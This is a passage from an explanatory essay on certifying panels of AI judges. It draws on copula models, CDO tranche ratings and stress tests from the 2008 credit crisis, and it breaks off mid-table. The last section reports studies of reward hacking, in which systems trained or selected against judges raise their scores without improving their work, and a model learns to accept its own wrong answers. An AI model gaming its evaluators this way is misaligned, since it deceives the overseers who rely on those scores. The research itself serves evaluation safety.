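Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula on a task that resembles judging. They turned each of 4,183 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam set into two yes-or-no questions, one proposing the right answer and the other a wrong one. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to accept or reject each proposed answer. The researchers estimated a separate latent correlation for each of the 66 pairs of models, and the average was 0.55. Pairs from the same developer tended to have correlations of 0.7 to 0.8, and pairs from different developers 0.4 to 0.5.

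They then generated artificial errors from the fitted copula and compared them with the real ones. The pairs had to match because the researchers had fitted the copula to them. The better test was how many models erred on the same question, and the artificial counts were also close to the real ones. The researchers concluded that the copula is an appropriate model of language-model errors.

That conclusion is reasonable for most of the distribution, but a chart of how many models err together is a weak test of the cases where nearly all twelve fail. The researchers also pooled true and false proposals, although only joint failures on false proposals matter for a certificate.

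Turkmen and colleagues also used the single-factor version to find the lowest error rate that any method of combining verdicts could reach with any number of models. For models that each err on 10% of items, with a latent correlation of 0.55, that minimum is 4.2%. In their medical test, choosing models for the information each one adds, instead of taking the most accurate ones, reduced the error rate from 17.0% to 16.3%.

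A rough calculation for Kohli's nine judges on MNLI also supports the copula. At their error rate of about a third, the average error correlation of 0.391 corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59. The single-factor copula then predicts that all nine fail on about 5.3% of items, close to the actual 5.1%. A model with one blind spot and otherwise independent errors, fitted to the same pairs, predicts 16%. So real panels don't always have a large block of items that every judge gets wrong. But joint failures were common here because the judges erred so often, and a certificate concerns much more accurate panels.

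### A gap with 67 models

In June 2026, Chen compared the copula with a direct count for a much larger group: 67 models from 21 developers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All of them answered the same 330 competition mathematics problems and got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong.

The single-factor copula predicted that every judge would fail on 2.1% of the problems, or about seven. Chen then gave each of the 2,211 pairs its own latent correlation, which raised the prediction only to 2.3%. A Clayton copula, which assumes a stronger link between extreme outcomes, gave 2.6%. All three predictions are below the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, 3.0% to 8.1%. When Chen also allowed for uncertainty in the correlation, the actual rate was between 1.7 and 3.4 times the single-factor prediction, at 90% confidence.

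Chen repeated the comparison on random groups of each size drawn from the 67 models, and the gap grew with the number of models. The prediction was exact for two models, since the copula was fitted to pairs, but for all 67 the actual rate was 2.5 times the prediction. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, because the joint failure rate can't fall below the share of items in the blind spot, while the copula's prediction keeps falling towards zero as models are added. In the example with a 3% blind spot, all 67 models in a panel would still fail together on 3.0% of items, but the copula would predict about 0.01%.

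On a second set of 298 harder problems, all 67 models failed together on 13, or 4.4%. This was 8.3 times the single-factor prediction, but the larger ratio doesn't mean the models shared more errors. The average latent correlation was 0.69 on this set, compared with 0.78 on the first, and that difference alone cut the prediction by more than half. With a correlation of 0.78, the ratio would have been 3.3. A small error in the correlation can therefore change the predicted rate a lot.

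Chen also had 18 models write programs for 63 difficult contest problems and ran the programs against tests. All 18 failed on five problems (7.9%), which was 3.1 times the single-factor prediction. But the copula predicted about three joint failures when it used a separate correlation for each pair of models. Five is not clearly different from three, because the confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. The programming result agrees with the mathematics but adds little evidence against this version of the copula.

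Marking errors could explain part of the gap in mathematics. A program marked the answers by comparing them with a key, so a wrong key, or a right answer in an unexpected form, would look like a joint failure. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for the leading models of mid-2026 on school competition problems. If ten of the 17 joint failures were marking errors, the joint failure rate would fall to 2.1%, the same as the original prediction, although correcting the marks would lower the prediction too. Checking the 17 problems by hand could settle this. The programming result is less vulnerable to marking errors, because Chen kept only problems where a known correct program passed the tests.

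### What carries over to judges

Chen's models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the 5.2% and the factor of 2.5 can't be used in a certificate for a panel of judges. Judging may be easier or harder than answering. A judge that cannot solve a problem may still notice that an answer contradicts itself, but one that makes the same mistake as the system will confidently pass the wrong answer. Lucky guesses made joint failures rarer in Chen's multiple-choice test, and they also do so when a judge has only two possible verdicts.

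The gap that Chen measured with 67 judges would be smaller with three to nine. This is only mildly reassuring, because the table of nine judges shows that a 3% blind spot can produce a tenfold gap even at that size.

The mathematical result applies fully to AI judges, because it holds for any set of right and wrong records. No calculation from pairs of judges can rule out a shared blind spot, however many items went into the correlations. A developer should therefore report the counted joint failure rate with its upper confidence bound, and use a copula's estimate as a check. If the counted rate is well above the copula's estimate, the outputs that fooled every judge probably have something in common and are worth reading.

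### Tail dependence

Critics of the Gaussian copula often point to its lack of tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together however extreme they are. The coefficient of tail dependence measures this tendency for two hidden scores. When the first score is among its worst 10%, the second is among its own worst 10% some fraction of the time. The coefficient is the limit of that fraction as the 10% shrinks to 1%, 0.1% and so on toward zero.

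In a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5, the answers are 32%, 13% and 5.4%, and they continue to fall towards zero, as they do at any correlation below 1. The copula therefore treats the most extreme outcomes as almost independent, which is a worrying assumption for a security that is supposed to fail only in a catastrophe. In a Clayton copula, the answers approach a limit above zero. That limit was 69% for the Clayton copula that Chen fitted to the mathematics results.

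Chen's results suggest that tail dependence is not the main problem for panels, because the Clayton copula also predicted only half of the actual joint failures. In the nine-judge example, a Clayton copula fitted to the same pairs gives a joint failure rate of 0.23%, lower than the Gaussian figure of 0.29%. Tail dependence describes what happens to two judges as their errors become rarer, whereas the problem for panels is what happens as more judges are added while each one's error rate stays the same. Under either copula, at least one judge will get any given item right if the panel is large enough. Chen therefore attributes the excess failures to a common mode, a set of items on which all the models fail together however many there are.

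### One pool, several correlations

Traders in CDOs could see a similar fault in the prices. Starting in 2003 and 2004, investment banks traded standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, so each tranche had a public price. A trader could run the copula backwards from that price to find the implied correlation, which is the correlation at which the copula reproduces the price. Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) stress in *Credit Models and the Crisis* that this standard practice was a drastic simplification, because a list of 125 companies has 7,750 pairs and one number replaced all their correlations.

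If the model had been right, every tranche of the same pool would have implied the same correlation, but the correlation varied from tranche to tranche. Quants, the traders' modellers, told MacKenzie and Spears (2014, *'A device for being able to book P&L'*) that the most senior tranche always needed a higher correlation than the middle ones. Traders were in effect using incompatible models of the same companies for different tranches.

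A panel with a shared blind spot shows the same pattern. In the nine-judge example, the pairs imply a latent correlation of 0.54, but a Gaussian copula reproduces the joint failure rate of 3.0% only with a correlation of about 0.88. The gap is smaller in Chen's mathematics results, where the pairs give 0.78 and the joint failures give 0.89. A developer can check whether the correlation that fits two judges also fits five or nine. If it doesn't, the copula has the wrong shape for that panel.

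However, prices are less direct evidence than counted errors. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that investors wouldn't bother with the paperwork for a very safe tranche unless it paid some minimum return, even if the fair return under the model was lower. Part of the high correlation implied by senior tranche prices may therefore have reflected this minimum return rather than the losses investors expected.

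In 2006, Brigo and colleagues had published models that could fit the prices of all the tranches at once. These models gave a small but distinct probability to very large losses, as if whole sectors of the economy might default together. Such joint defaults are the credit market's equivalent of AI judges all failing because they share a blind spot.

At times, no correlation allowed the copula to reproduce some tranche prices. This happened in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk and several hedge funds rushed to close similar trades, causing large moves in tranche prices. It happened more often from 2007, when the price of insuring the safest tranches rose sharply. Banks responded by changing another assumption, the share of a loan that lenders recover after a default, and kept using the copula.

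### Did the formula cause the crisis?

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) put much of the blame on Li's formula. He argued that people largely ignored warnings about its limits because it had become so entrenched and was making them so much money.

MacKenzie and Spears reply that users of the Gaussian copula knew its faults. They had interviewed eight quants before the crisis, five of whom gave an opinion of it. All five mentioned its trouble fitting tranche prices, and four were clearly critical. The sample is small, and the 2005 episode may have influenced their answers. But there is also written evidence from before the crisis. Brigo and colleagues point to their own warnings and to a 2006 London conference, organised by practitioners, on "life after copulas".

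The quants kept using the formula because their banks' procedures depended on it. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the whole expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants would allow this only if they trusted the valuation, and they trusted the model that everyone else used. Risk controllers also used that model to decide whether a trade was properly hedged, so a quant with a better one would have seemed to be hedging incorrectly, perhaps for years. Even J.P. Morgan, whose quants had devised the version that became standard, adopted it internally only after other banks had.

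The banks' most sophisticated users of the copula lost money on CDOs of company debt, but not enough to bring down a large bank. The worst losses came from CDOs made of mortgage-backed securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Many of the firms that created these CDOs did little modelling of their own and relied on the rating agencies. The agencies mostly used simpler, one-period relatives of Li's model. Standard & Poor's moved to a version like Li's only in December 2005, and Fitch never did.

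MacKenzie and Spears give more weight to how the agencies worked. One group rated the mortgage-backed securities, and another then rated the CDOs built from them, with much the same methods it used for company debt. The agencies estimated default rates from years when house prices were rising, and they chose modest correlations, largely by judgement. Bankers who knew the agencies' models could design securities to suit them.

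This reply explains the cause of the crisis more convincingly than Salmon's charge does. A Gaussian copula with much higher default rates and correlations would have allowed only small AAA tranches, even with its faulty treatment of extreme losses. But Salmon was right that the warnings changed very little. The people who understood the formula's faults kept using it, and many investors who relied on the ratings never examined the calculation.

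## Stress-testing the estimate

A joint failure rate comes from one set of outputs, and a rate calculated with a copula also depends on assumptions about the hardest items. Either rate can be wrong by the time someone relies on the certificate. A stress test changes the data or assumptions behind the estimate and recalculates it, which shows how large an error there can be before the certificate no longer holds.

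### Three kinds of stress test

The simplest stress test changes one parameter and leaves the rest of the model alone. Standard & Poor's added this to its reviews of CDOs backed by company debt in 2009. According to Asset Securitization Report's *S&P's Revised CDO Criteria to Result in Downgrades*, the agency's analysts change four parameters, including the correlation and the share of a loan that lenders recover after a default, and see how far each rating moves.

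A scenario test assumes an event, such as the default of the ten largest borrowers in a pool, and checks whether the security survives. The test doesn't require an estimate of how likely the event is, so the result doesn't depend on the correlation model.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. S&P Global Ratings' *BSL CLO Primer* (2025) gives an example using a collateralized loan obligation (CLO), a CDO backed by loans to companies with weak credit. For each tranche, the agency calculates a break-even default rate, the largest share of the pool that can default with the tranche still paying in full. In one sample CLO, the AAA tranche broke even at 62.7%. The agency's standard for AAA required it to survive a default rate of 57.9%, which left a cushion of 4.8 percentage points.

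A developer can do the same for a panel. In the earlier example, nine judges each pass 10% of bad outputs and share a blind spot that covers 3% of them. Suppose that approval must be unanimous, one output in ten is bad, and the certificate's limit is 0.5% bad outputs among those passed. If the judges pass every good output, the true share is 0.33% and the certificate holds. It fails if the joint failure rate on bad outputs rises from 3% to above about 4.5%, if the share of bad outputs produced rises from 10% to just over 14%, or if the panel rejects more than about a third of good outputs. The panel would reject that many if each judge independently rejected about 4.5% of them. This last condition is easy to miss because the judges still pass the same number of bad outputs, which now make up a larger share of what passes.

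### A simulated CDO under stress

Coval and colleagues simulated forty pools of 100 bonds, starting with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche bore the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche everything beyond 12%. They cut the second CDO, built from the forty middle tranches, at the same points. They then stressed two parameters, one at a time, and the table gives each tranche's resulting rating. A dash means the tranche was too weak to rate.

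| Stress | Junior | Middle | Senior | Second CDO, junior | Second CDO, middle | Second CDO, senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | BBB- | AAA | C | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.40 | D | BB- | A+ | D | B+ | AAA |
| Correlation 0.60 | C | B+ | BBB- | – | C | AAA |
| Correlation 0.80 | CC | B+ | BB | – | CC | AA+ |
| Default probability 7.5% | – | B+ | AAA | – | BBB- | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | – | CCC | A+ | – | – | AAA |
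| Default probability 12.5% | – | CC | BBB- | – | – | B- |

A higher correlation bunches defaults together without changing the pool's expected loss. More pools have almost no defaults, which helps the junior tranche, and more have very many, which hurts the senior one. The expected payoff of an ordinary pool's middle tranche is lowest at a correlation of about 0.80, where it is roughly 10% below the baseline. It rises again at higher correlations because more of the losses fall on the senior tranche.

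Doubling the default probability from 5% to 10% cuts the expected payoff by 55% for the junior tranche, 8% for the middle one and 0.01% for the senior one.

The correlations in the table are probably much weaker than their labels suggest. In the published baseline, the junior tranche has a 97.5% chance of a loss and the middle tranche 2.1%. The single-factor copula gives almost exactly these figures if the baseline's 0.20 is √ρ, the weight on the variable that all the bonds share, which makes the latent correlation ρ only 0.04. A latent correlation of 0.20 would give about 85% and 9%. On this reading, the default correlation is about 0.01 in the baseline and about 0.04, 0.13 and 0.31 in the three higher-correlation rows. The senior tranche would lose its AAA rating when the default correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so the ratings would be even more fragile than the labels suggest.

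### Judges that check judges

The second CDO magnifies errors because its losses depend on how many middle tranches fail, and that number rises sharply with the bonds' default probability. In the baseline, each middle tranche has a 2.1% chance of a loss, so on average 0.8 of the forty have one. When the bonds' default probability rises from 5% to 7.5%, that chance rises to about 11%, and the average rises to more than four. This change lowers the bonds' rating only from BB+ to BB-, but it lowers the second CDO's middle tranche from AAA to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. At a default probability of 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff.

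This simulation understates the risk because it treats the forty pools as independent. Coval and colleagues note that different mortgage pools often held loans from the same places and years. They also cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs built from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Of 30 AAA tranches of asset-backed CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk by the following summer.

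AI judges can form a second layer too. One panel may review what another has passed, or a model may supply the labels that developers use to calibrate the judges. Suppose a second panel with the same 3% joint failure rate reviews everything the nine judges accept. If the two panels fail independently, 0.09% of bad outputs get through both. If each panel's true rate is 6%, 0.36% get through, so a twofold error in each layer becomes a fourfold error in the result. If the rates are 3% but both panels have the same blind spot, 3% get through, about 33 times the 0.09% calculated by assuming independence.

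When the second model supplies the labels, a shared blind spot makes the developer underestimate the joint failure rate. If that model also misses two-thirds of the outputs that all nine judges wrongly accept, the developer will measure a rate of about 1% instead of 3%. More labels from the same model would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias. To stress-test any second layer, the developer therefore assumes that it shares the whole blind spot until people have checked a sample of the outputs both layers accepted.

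### Shared failures that a correlation can hide

Varying the correlation is a poor test for blind spots. In the nine-judge example, the latent correlation estimated from pairs of judges is 0.54, and the Gaussian copula predicts that 0.29% of bad outputs pass all nine judges. Raising the correlation to 0.65 increases the prediction to about 0.7%, still less than a quarter of the true rate.

De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026), in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*, prove a general result of this kind. They start with a model of how several risks are linked and replace its most extreme part with a rare event in which the risks all reach their worst values together. Each risk keeps its own loss distribution, and the original model remains almost correct. Yet for sufficiently extreme losses, the worst case is as bad as if the links were unknown. In their credit example, a small departure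 from a Gaussian copula can put the whole portfolio at risk.

For errors recorded as 0 or 1, they also derive how large the rare event can be without changing the correlation between two risks by more than ε. If the errors are otherwise independent and each has probability *p*, the limit is

ε*p* / (1 − *p* + ε*p*)

With *p* at 10% and ε at 0.02, this comes to 0.22%. Nine judges could therefore all pass one bad output in 450, instead of the one in a billion expected under independence, even though the correlation between each pair is only 0.02. With 300 bad outputs, the sampling error in one pair's correlation is about 0.06. The average over all 36 pairs has a smaller error, but 0.02 would still be close to the smallest correlation it can detect.

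The theorem shows that such events are possible, but not how common they are. It means that a developer who wants to know what a rare shared failure would do has to impose one.

### Fitch's assumption about house prices

In March 2007, an investor put such a scenario to Fitch on a conference call about the agency's ratings of subprime mortgage securities. Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, recounts the call in *Absence of Fear* (Rodriguez, 2007), a speech to Chicago financial analysts. One of his colleagues asked what drove Fitch's model, and Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and house prices rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years.

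The colleague then asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time. Fitch answered that the model would start to break down. If prices fell by 1% or 2% for a long time, it would break down completely, and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

This is an investor's account of the call, and Rodriguez was already very pessimistic about the housing market. Even so, the answers are remarkable because the scenario was so mild. In the same speech, he cited estimates that house prices would have to fall by 22% to 28% to return to their earlier relation to rents and consumer prices. Fitch's staff could apparently say immediately what a 2% fall would do. They only had to be willing to let prices fall in the calculation that set the ratings, which didn't require a better copula.

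Rodriguez also cites a study of Alt-A mortgages, which went to borrowers with good credit scores but often little proof of income. Between 1998 and 2006, the average score stayed at about 706, while the share of loans on which borrowers could pay only the interest rose from 0.1% to 35.6%, and the share on which the debt could grow rose from zero to 42.2%. An analyst who relied on the scores would have missed these changes. The developer of a panel runs the same risk when the model under test is upgraded and its outputs look as polished as before but contain different errors.

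### Tests that bypass the correlation model

After the crisis, Standard & Poor's added tests that a tranche must pass regardless of what the correlation model predicts. GlobalCapital's *S&P updates criteria, CDOs on negative watch* describes the 2009 version. A AAA tranche had to survive the default of the two largest borrowers in the pool whatever their rating, the six largest rated BBB+ or lower, and the ten largest rated B+ or lower, along with several similar combinations. The test assumed lenders would recover only 5% of what these borrowers owed. Tranches rated from AAA to AA- also had to survive the default of every borrower in the pool's largest industry, with 17% recovered, or pass an alternative test of industry concentration.

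Standard & Poor's also raised the correlations in its model, to 0.2 for two companies in the same industry and 0.075 for companies in different industries, but it kept the extra tests. In its 2025 primer, S&P Global Ratings still calls them "outside-the-model tests", meant to cover sudden events and the risk that the model is wrong.

A well-diversified pool passes these tests easily. Cordell, Roberts and Schwert report in *CLO Performance* that a standard CLO contract limits any one company to 2% of the pool and any one industry to 15%. Even at those limits, the pool could lose at most 19% from its ten largest borrowers and about 12% from its largest industry. About 36% of a typical recent CLO lies below the AAA tranche and would absorb those losses first. The tests matter for concentrated pools, and an AI panel is always concentrated by this standard. In a panel of nine, a company that supplies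 three judges has a third of the votes.

The agency also wrote rules for CDOs containing other CDOs. According to GlobalCapital, if company-debt CDOs made up more than 20% of the exposures, each of those inner CDOs had to pass the extra tests. If they failed, the agency would rate the outer CDO no higher than A+ unless it had enough protection to absorb the losses that the inner CDOs could not. If company-debt CDOs made up less than 20%, the agency counted them all as one industry. A developer could apply the same principle to layered panels by giving no credit for a second layer until the first has passed its own stress tests or the second is shown to catch what the first misses.

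### How far off the agencies' correlations were

The agencies' record gives some idea of how severe a stress should be. For CLOs, they assumed a default correlation of 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) estimates 0.12, after allowing for risk factors that analysts can observe and for frailty, the unobserved common cause. Nickerson and Griffin calculate that the assumed correlations understated the credit risk of CLOs by 26%.

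The correlation was therefore 12 times the pre-crisis assumption, but the chance of joint default rose by a much smaller factor. If two loans each have a 5% chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.30% at a correlation of 0.01 and 0.82% at 0.12. Joint default is thus 2.8 times as likely at 0.12 as at 0.01, and 2.1 times as likely as at the post-crisis figure of 0.03. The factor is bigger for large groups of loans. If the correlations in the simulated CDO are as weak as they appear, its baseline matches the agencies' pre-crisis assumption, and Nickerson and Griffin's estimate is close to the row labelled 0.60, where the senior tranche falls from AAA to BBB-.

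### The loan pools that survived

The senior tranches of real CLOs nevertheless came through 2008 with few losses. Cordell and colleagues assembled data on 2,131 CLOs issued from 1997 onwards. Of the tranches issued up to 2013, only 0.23% of those rated investment grade and 1.48% of those rated lower had defaulted by March 2021. Standard & Poor's counted 40 defaults among more than 4,300 ratings on deals made before 2010, and 15 of the 40 began as investment grade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CLOs Have Seen Only Five Defaults in a Decade*. None of the defaulted tranches had a AAA rating, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Get to Know CLOs*. In the same crisis, many AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs defaulted.

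Cordell and colleagues conclude that the evidence is inconsistent with inflated ratings, because CLO tranches defaulted less often than company bonds with the same grade. They accept the objection that the ratings may be inflated and the shock that would reveal it may not have come yet. Senior tranches are built to fail only in a catastrophe, so investors would see few defaults for a long time whether the ratings were right or too high. Losses can also arrive late. S&P Global Ratings' *CLO Note Default* (2018) describes a tranche of the Airlie CLO that was issued with a BB rating in December 2006 and defaulted in November 2017.

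The thousands of surviving tranches also amount to far fewer separate tests, because CLOs hold loans to many of the same companies. The average US CLO today holds loans to more than 300 companies, but all US CLOs together hold loans to only about 1,600, and the largest 250 make up half of the assets. If these companies survive a recession, nearly every CLO does too.

CLOs had other protection, so their low losses don't show that 0.01 was the right correlation. Before the crisis, about 28% of the average CLO lay below the AAA tranches, compared with 12% in the simulation. When too many loans default or lose their ratings, the contract requires interest meant for investors in the riskiest tranches to be used to repay senior investors instead. In the crisis, equity investors in most CLOs received nothing for a time. CLO managers could also reinvest in cheap loans while their own borrowing costs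 stayed fixed. With enough protection, a security can survive a bad estimate of correlation. A panel's protection is the gap between its measured failure rate and the rate stated in its certificate, so an error in the correlation does most harm when that gap is small.

The LSTA, the trade association of the US loan market, defends CLOs by citing a Bank of America reverse stress test. In that test, AA tranches lost money only if defaults reached nearly seven times their level in the financial crisis, and AAA tranches never did. However, this result depends on the assumption that lenders recover as much after a default as they have in the past. Ignoring interest payments, a AAA tranche with 36% of the pool beneath it cannot lose money if lenders recover at least 64%. If they recover half, it starts to lose money when 72% of the loans default, and if they recover 17%, it starts to lose money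 at 43%.

Severe stresses can also flag debt that turns out to be sound. When Standard & Poor's changed its criteria in 2009, it warned that it might downgrade 4,790 tranches worth about $578 billion. Some were CLO tranches that later paid in full. CLOs have shown more signs of strain recently. PGIM's *CLOs Uncovered* reports more than 100 downgrades of junior US tranches by Standard & Poor's in 2025, and the first default of a European CLO tranche issued since the crisis. So far, the damage has been in the lower tranches.

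### A stress protocol for a panel

The protocol below adapts these methods to AI judges. Researchers have already tried some of its steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Double the shared blind spot | Proposal |
| Treat judges from one vendor as one | Proposal, modelled on the agencies' treatment of industries; Kohli tried a related test with one judge per model family |
| Substitute a stronger generator | Recommended in *Checking the Checkers*; *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated judges on weaker and stronger models |
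| Change the domain and format | Tried by Kohli with judges and by Chen with models that answer questions |
| Plant known errors | Tried by Apollo Research, and by Zubeldia and colleagues |

Doubling the blind spot is a moderate stress. If a developer finds nine joint failures in 300 bad outputs, the measured rate is 3% and the 95% upper bound is about 5.2%, so doubling the rate to 6% goes only slightly past that bound. By Nickerson and Griffin's figures, the rating agencies underestimated joint defaults in pairs of loans by a larger factor, 2.8. A developer with a much larger sample has less sampling error, so doubling leaves more room for changes in the outputs or the judges.

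One test treats judges from the same vendor as a single judge by assuming that they always make the same mistakes. A harsher test follows the agency's industry test and assumes that the largest vendor's judges pass every bad output. The table shows the results if the nine judges in the example come from four vendors, with three judges from one vendor and two from each of the others. The judges' error rate outside the blind spot stays at 7.2%. As before, one output in ten is bad and the judges pass every good one.

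| Stress | Bad outputs passed, unanimity | Bad outputs passed, majority | Bad share of what passes, unanimity | Bad share of what passes, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Blind spot doubled | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Each vendor's judges always err together | 3.0% | 4.4% | 0.33% | 0.49% |
| Largest vendor's judges pass every bad output | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.33% | 1.0% |
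| Blind spot doubled and largest vendor's judges pass every bad output | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.66% | 1.3% |

If the blind spot doubles, a certified limit of 0.5% no longer holds under either rule. The vendor tests make no difference under unanimity, because the blind spot already accounts for nearly all the joint failures and the remaining judges catch the rest. They matter a great deal under majority rule, because once three judges are wrong, only two of the other six need to err for a bad output to pass.

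The vendor test also provides a check on a copula. If the developer had relied on the Gaussian copula's estimate of 0.29%, replacing nine judges with four would have raised it to about 1.1%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the number of judges, which doesn't matter when the judges share a blind spot.

Since judges from different vendors can also share mistakes, a developer should group any judges whose measured errors overlap heavily.

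In the third step, the developer collects bad outputs from a stronger model than the current one, labels them and counts the joint failures again. The joint failure rate may rise sharply without invalidating the certificate. Suppose the stronger model produces bad outputs 4% of the time instead of 10%, and has eliminated only errors that the panel would have caught. The outputs that fool all nine judges are still 0.3% of all outputs, but they now make up 7.5% of the bad ones instead of 3%. The bad share of what passes is 0.31%, almost the same as before. The certificate fails only if more than about 12% of the stronger model's bad outputs fool every judge, which could happen if the model makes new errors that are harder to detect. The developer should therefore report both how often the new model is wrong and how often the panel misses it.

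Changing the domain can reveal a weak spot that an average hides. Suppose a test covers ten subjects with equal numbers of bad outputs, and the panel passes 1% of the bad outputs in nine subjects and 21% in the tenth. The average is 3%, as in the example. But for a customer who uses the system only for the tenth subject, 2.3% of the passed outputs would be bad, more than four times the promised limit. The effective number of judges may not reveal the weak spot, since Kohli's panel had similar effective numbers on four test sets but very different accuracy.

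The format change has to be substantial. Kohli's rewording of the prompt barely changed the effective number of judges, while Chen's switch from multiple choice to written answers exposed many more joint failures. Comparable changes for judges would be to have them evaluate single outputs instead of pairs, or complete records of an agent's work instead of short answers.

Planted errors can measure how wide a blind spot is. For each output that fooled all nine judges, a person writes ten more with the same fault in different settings. If the panel passes nearly all of them, the judges generally miss that fault. If it catches most of them, something particular to the original output probably misled the judges. Planted errors can also work like the agency's extra tests. The developer lists faults too serious to miss, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion, and requires the panel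 to catch them whatever its overall failure rate. If the panel catches all of 59 varied examples of one fault, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such examples. That limit may still be too high for a fault that could do great harm, and a limit of 1% again takes 299 examples without a miss.

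## When the party being judged can influence the result

The stress tests above assume that outputs reach the panel regardless of how the judges will vote. In practice, many systems write several answers and submit the one their judges score highest, or are trained on the judges' verdicts. Both practices remove errors that some judges catch, since these score badly, but not errors that every judge misses, which score as well as good outputs. The shared errors therefore make up more of what passes, and a correlation between judges' errors measured on ordinary outputs no longer applies.

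### Picking the best of several candidates

The nine judges from the earlier example each pass 10% of bad outputs and share a blind spot that covers 3% of bad outputs. Suppose they accept every good output, and the system solves 90% of tasks on every attempt and fails the other 10% on every attempt. For each task, the system writes *n* candidates and submits the one that the most judges accept.

Selection makes no difference on the tasks the system can solve. On the tasks it can't solve, every candidate is bad, but each has an independent 3% chance of landing in the blind spot and winning all nine votes. With *n* candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97*ⁿ*.

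| Candidates per task | Failed tasks on which a bad output wins all nine votes | Bad share of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.33% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 38.6% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 85.8% | 8.7% |

With 16 candidates, the bad share is more than eight times the 0.5% limit used in the stress tests, even though the judges are the same. If the judges made independent errors, they would all wrongly accept the same candidate on only about one failed task in 16 million, even with 64 candidates.

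Selection also changes the correlation between two judges' errors. When no candidate falls in the blind spot, the best one usually gets only two or three votes. With 16 candidates, the correlation on the submitted bad outputs rises from 0.28 to about 0.50, and each judge's error rate on them rises from 10% to 54%.

The table shows a bad case. Candidates for the same task often repeat the same mistake, so 16 of them may give the system far fewer than 16 separate chances. On tasks the system sometimes solves, good candidates also compete for the nine votes.

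Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and judged them without seeing the tests. For a program picked at random, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true one. For the judge's favourite of the 16, the gap was 59 points. Choosing the favourite instead of a random program barely raised the share that worked, from 27% to 29%.

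For panels that average numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on how far the average overstates the winner's quality. Apart from an offset that is the same for every candidate, the expected overstatement is at most

σ √(2 ln *K* / effective number of judges)

where *K* is the number of candidates and σ is the typical size of one judge's error. With 16 candidates, the limit is 2.35σ for one judge and 0.78σ for nine independent judges. If the nine judges' score errors have a correlation of 0.39, it is 1.6σ. The formula assumes that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which correlations alone can't establish.

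Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between judges, which developers sometimes treat as a warning sign, can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If an output's true quality were lower and every judge overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same.

Five judges also chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The average of their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for about 37%. Across all the judges, panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 points, so pooling helped a little but left most of the gap to a perfect selector.

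### Reward models that share a preference

Training a system against judges goes further than selection, because the system learns which outputs pass and produces more of them. Developers have long done this with reward models, which are judges trained on people's preferences to score outputs. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system raises its score without improving its work.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether a group of five reward models was harder to exploit than one. In some groups, the models shared their pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text) and differed only in fine-tuning, while in others each model had its own pretraining run. The researchers used the reward models to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then had a larger reward model compare them with the original system's summaries. The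 chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared its pretraining, and 90% with a group that didn't.

When Eisenstein and colleagues trained systems against groups of reward models, some flaws grew anyway because every model in the group rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, but about half of the system's answers after training for helpfulness. Summaries doubled in length, while systems trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had produced outputs far from anything in the preference data, and that the reward models all made the same errors on those outputs.

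They also found that training against a single reward model made the reward models agree less, because the system had learned that model's quirks, which the others didn't share. Optimisation can therefore lower the correlation between judges when it targets one judge, or raise it when it targets the panel, as in the example of 16 candidates.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that a system aligned to a group of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable quality as the group grows, with the shortfall shrinking with the square root of the group's size. If the reward models share a bias, the system instead converges on what that bias favours.

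### Training against a panel from three families

Zhou ran the most direct test of a unanimous panel. The model Qwen3-4B answered school maths questions and judged its own answers without reference solutions, and Zhou trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning so that it was wrong about 80% of the time, which left plenty of errors to exploit. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

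Zhou then gave the same answers to judges from two other families. The last row of the table is calculated from the three judges' separate rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
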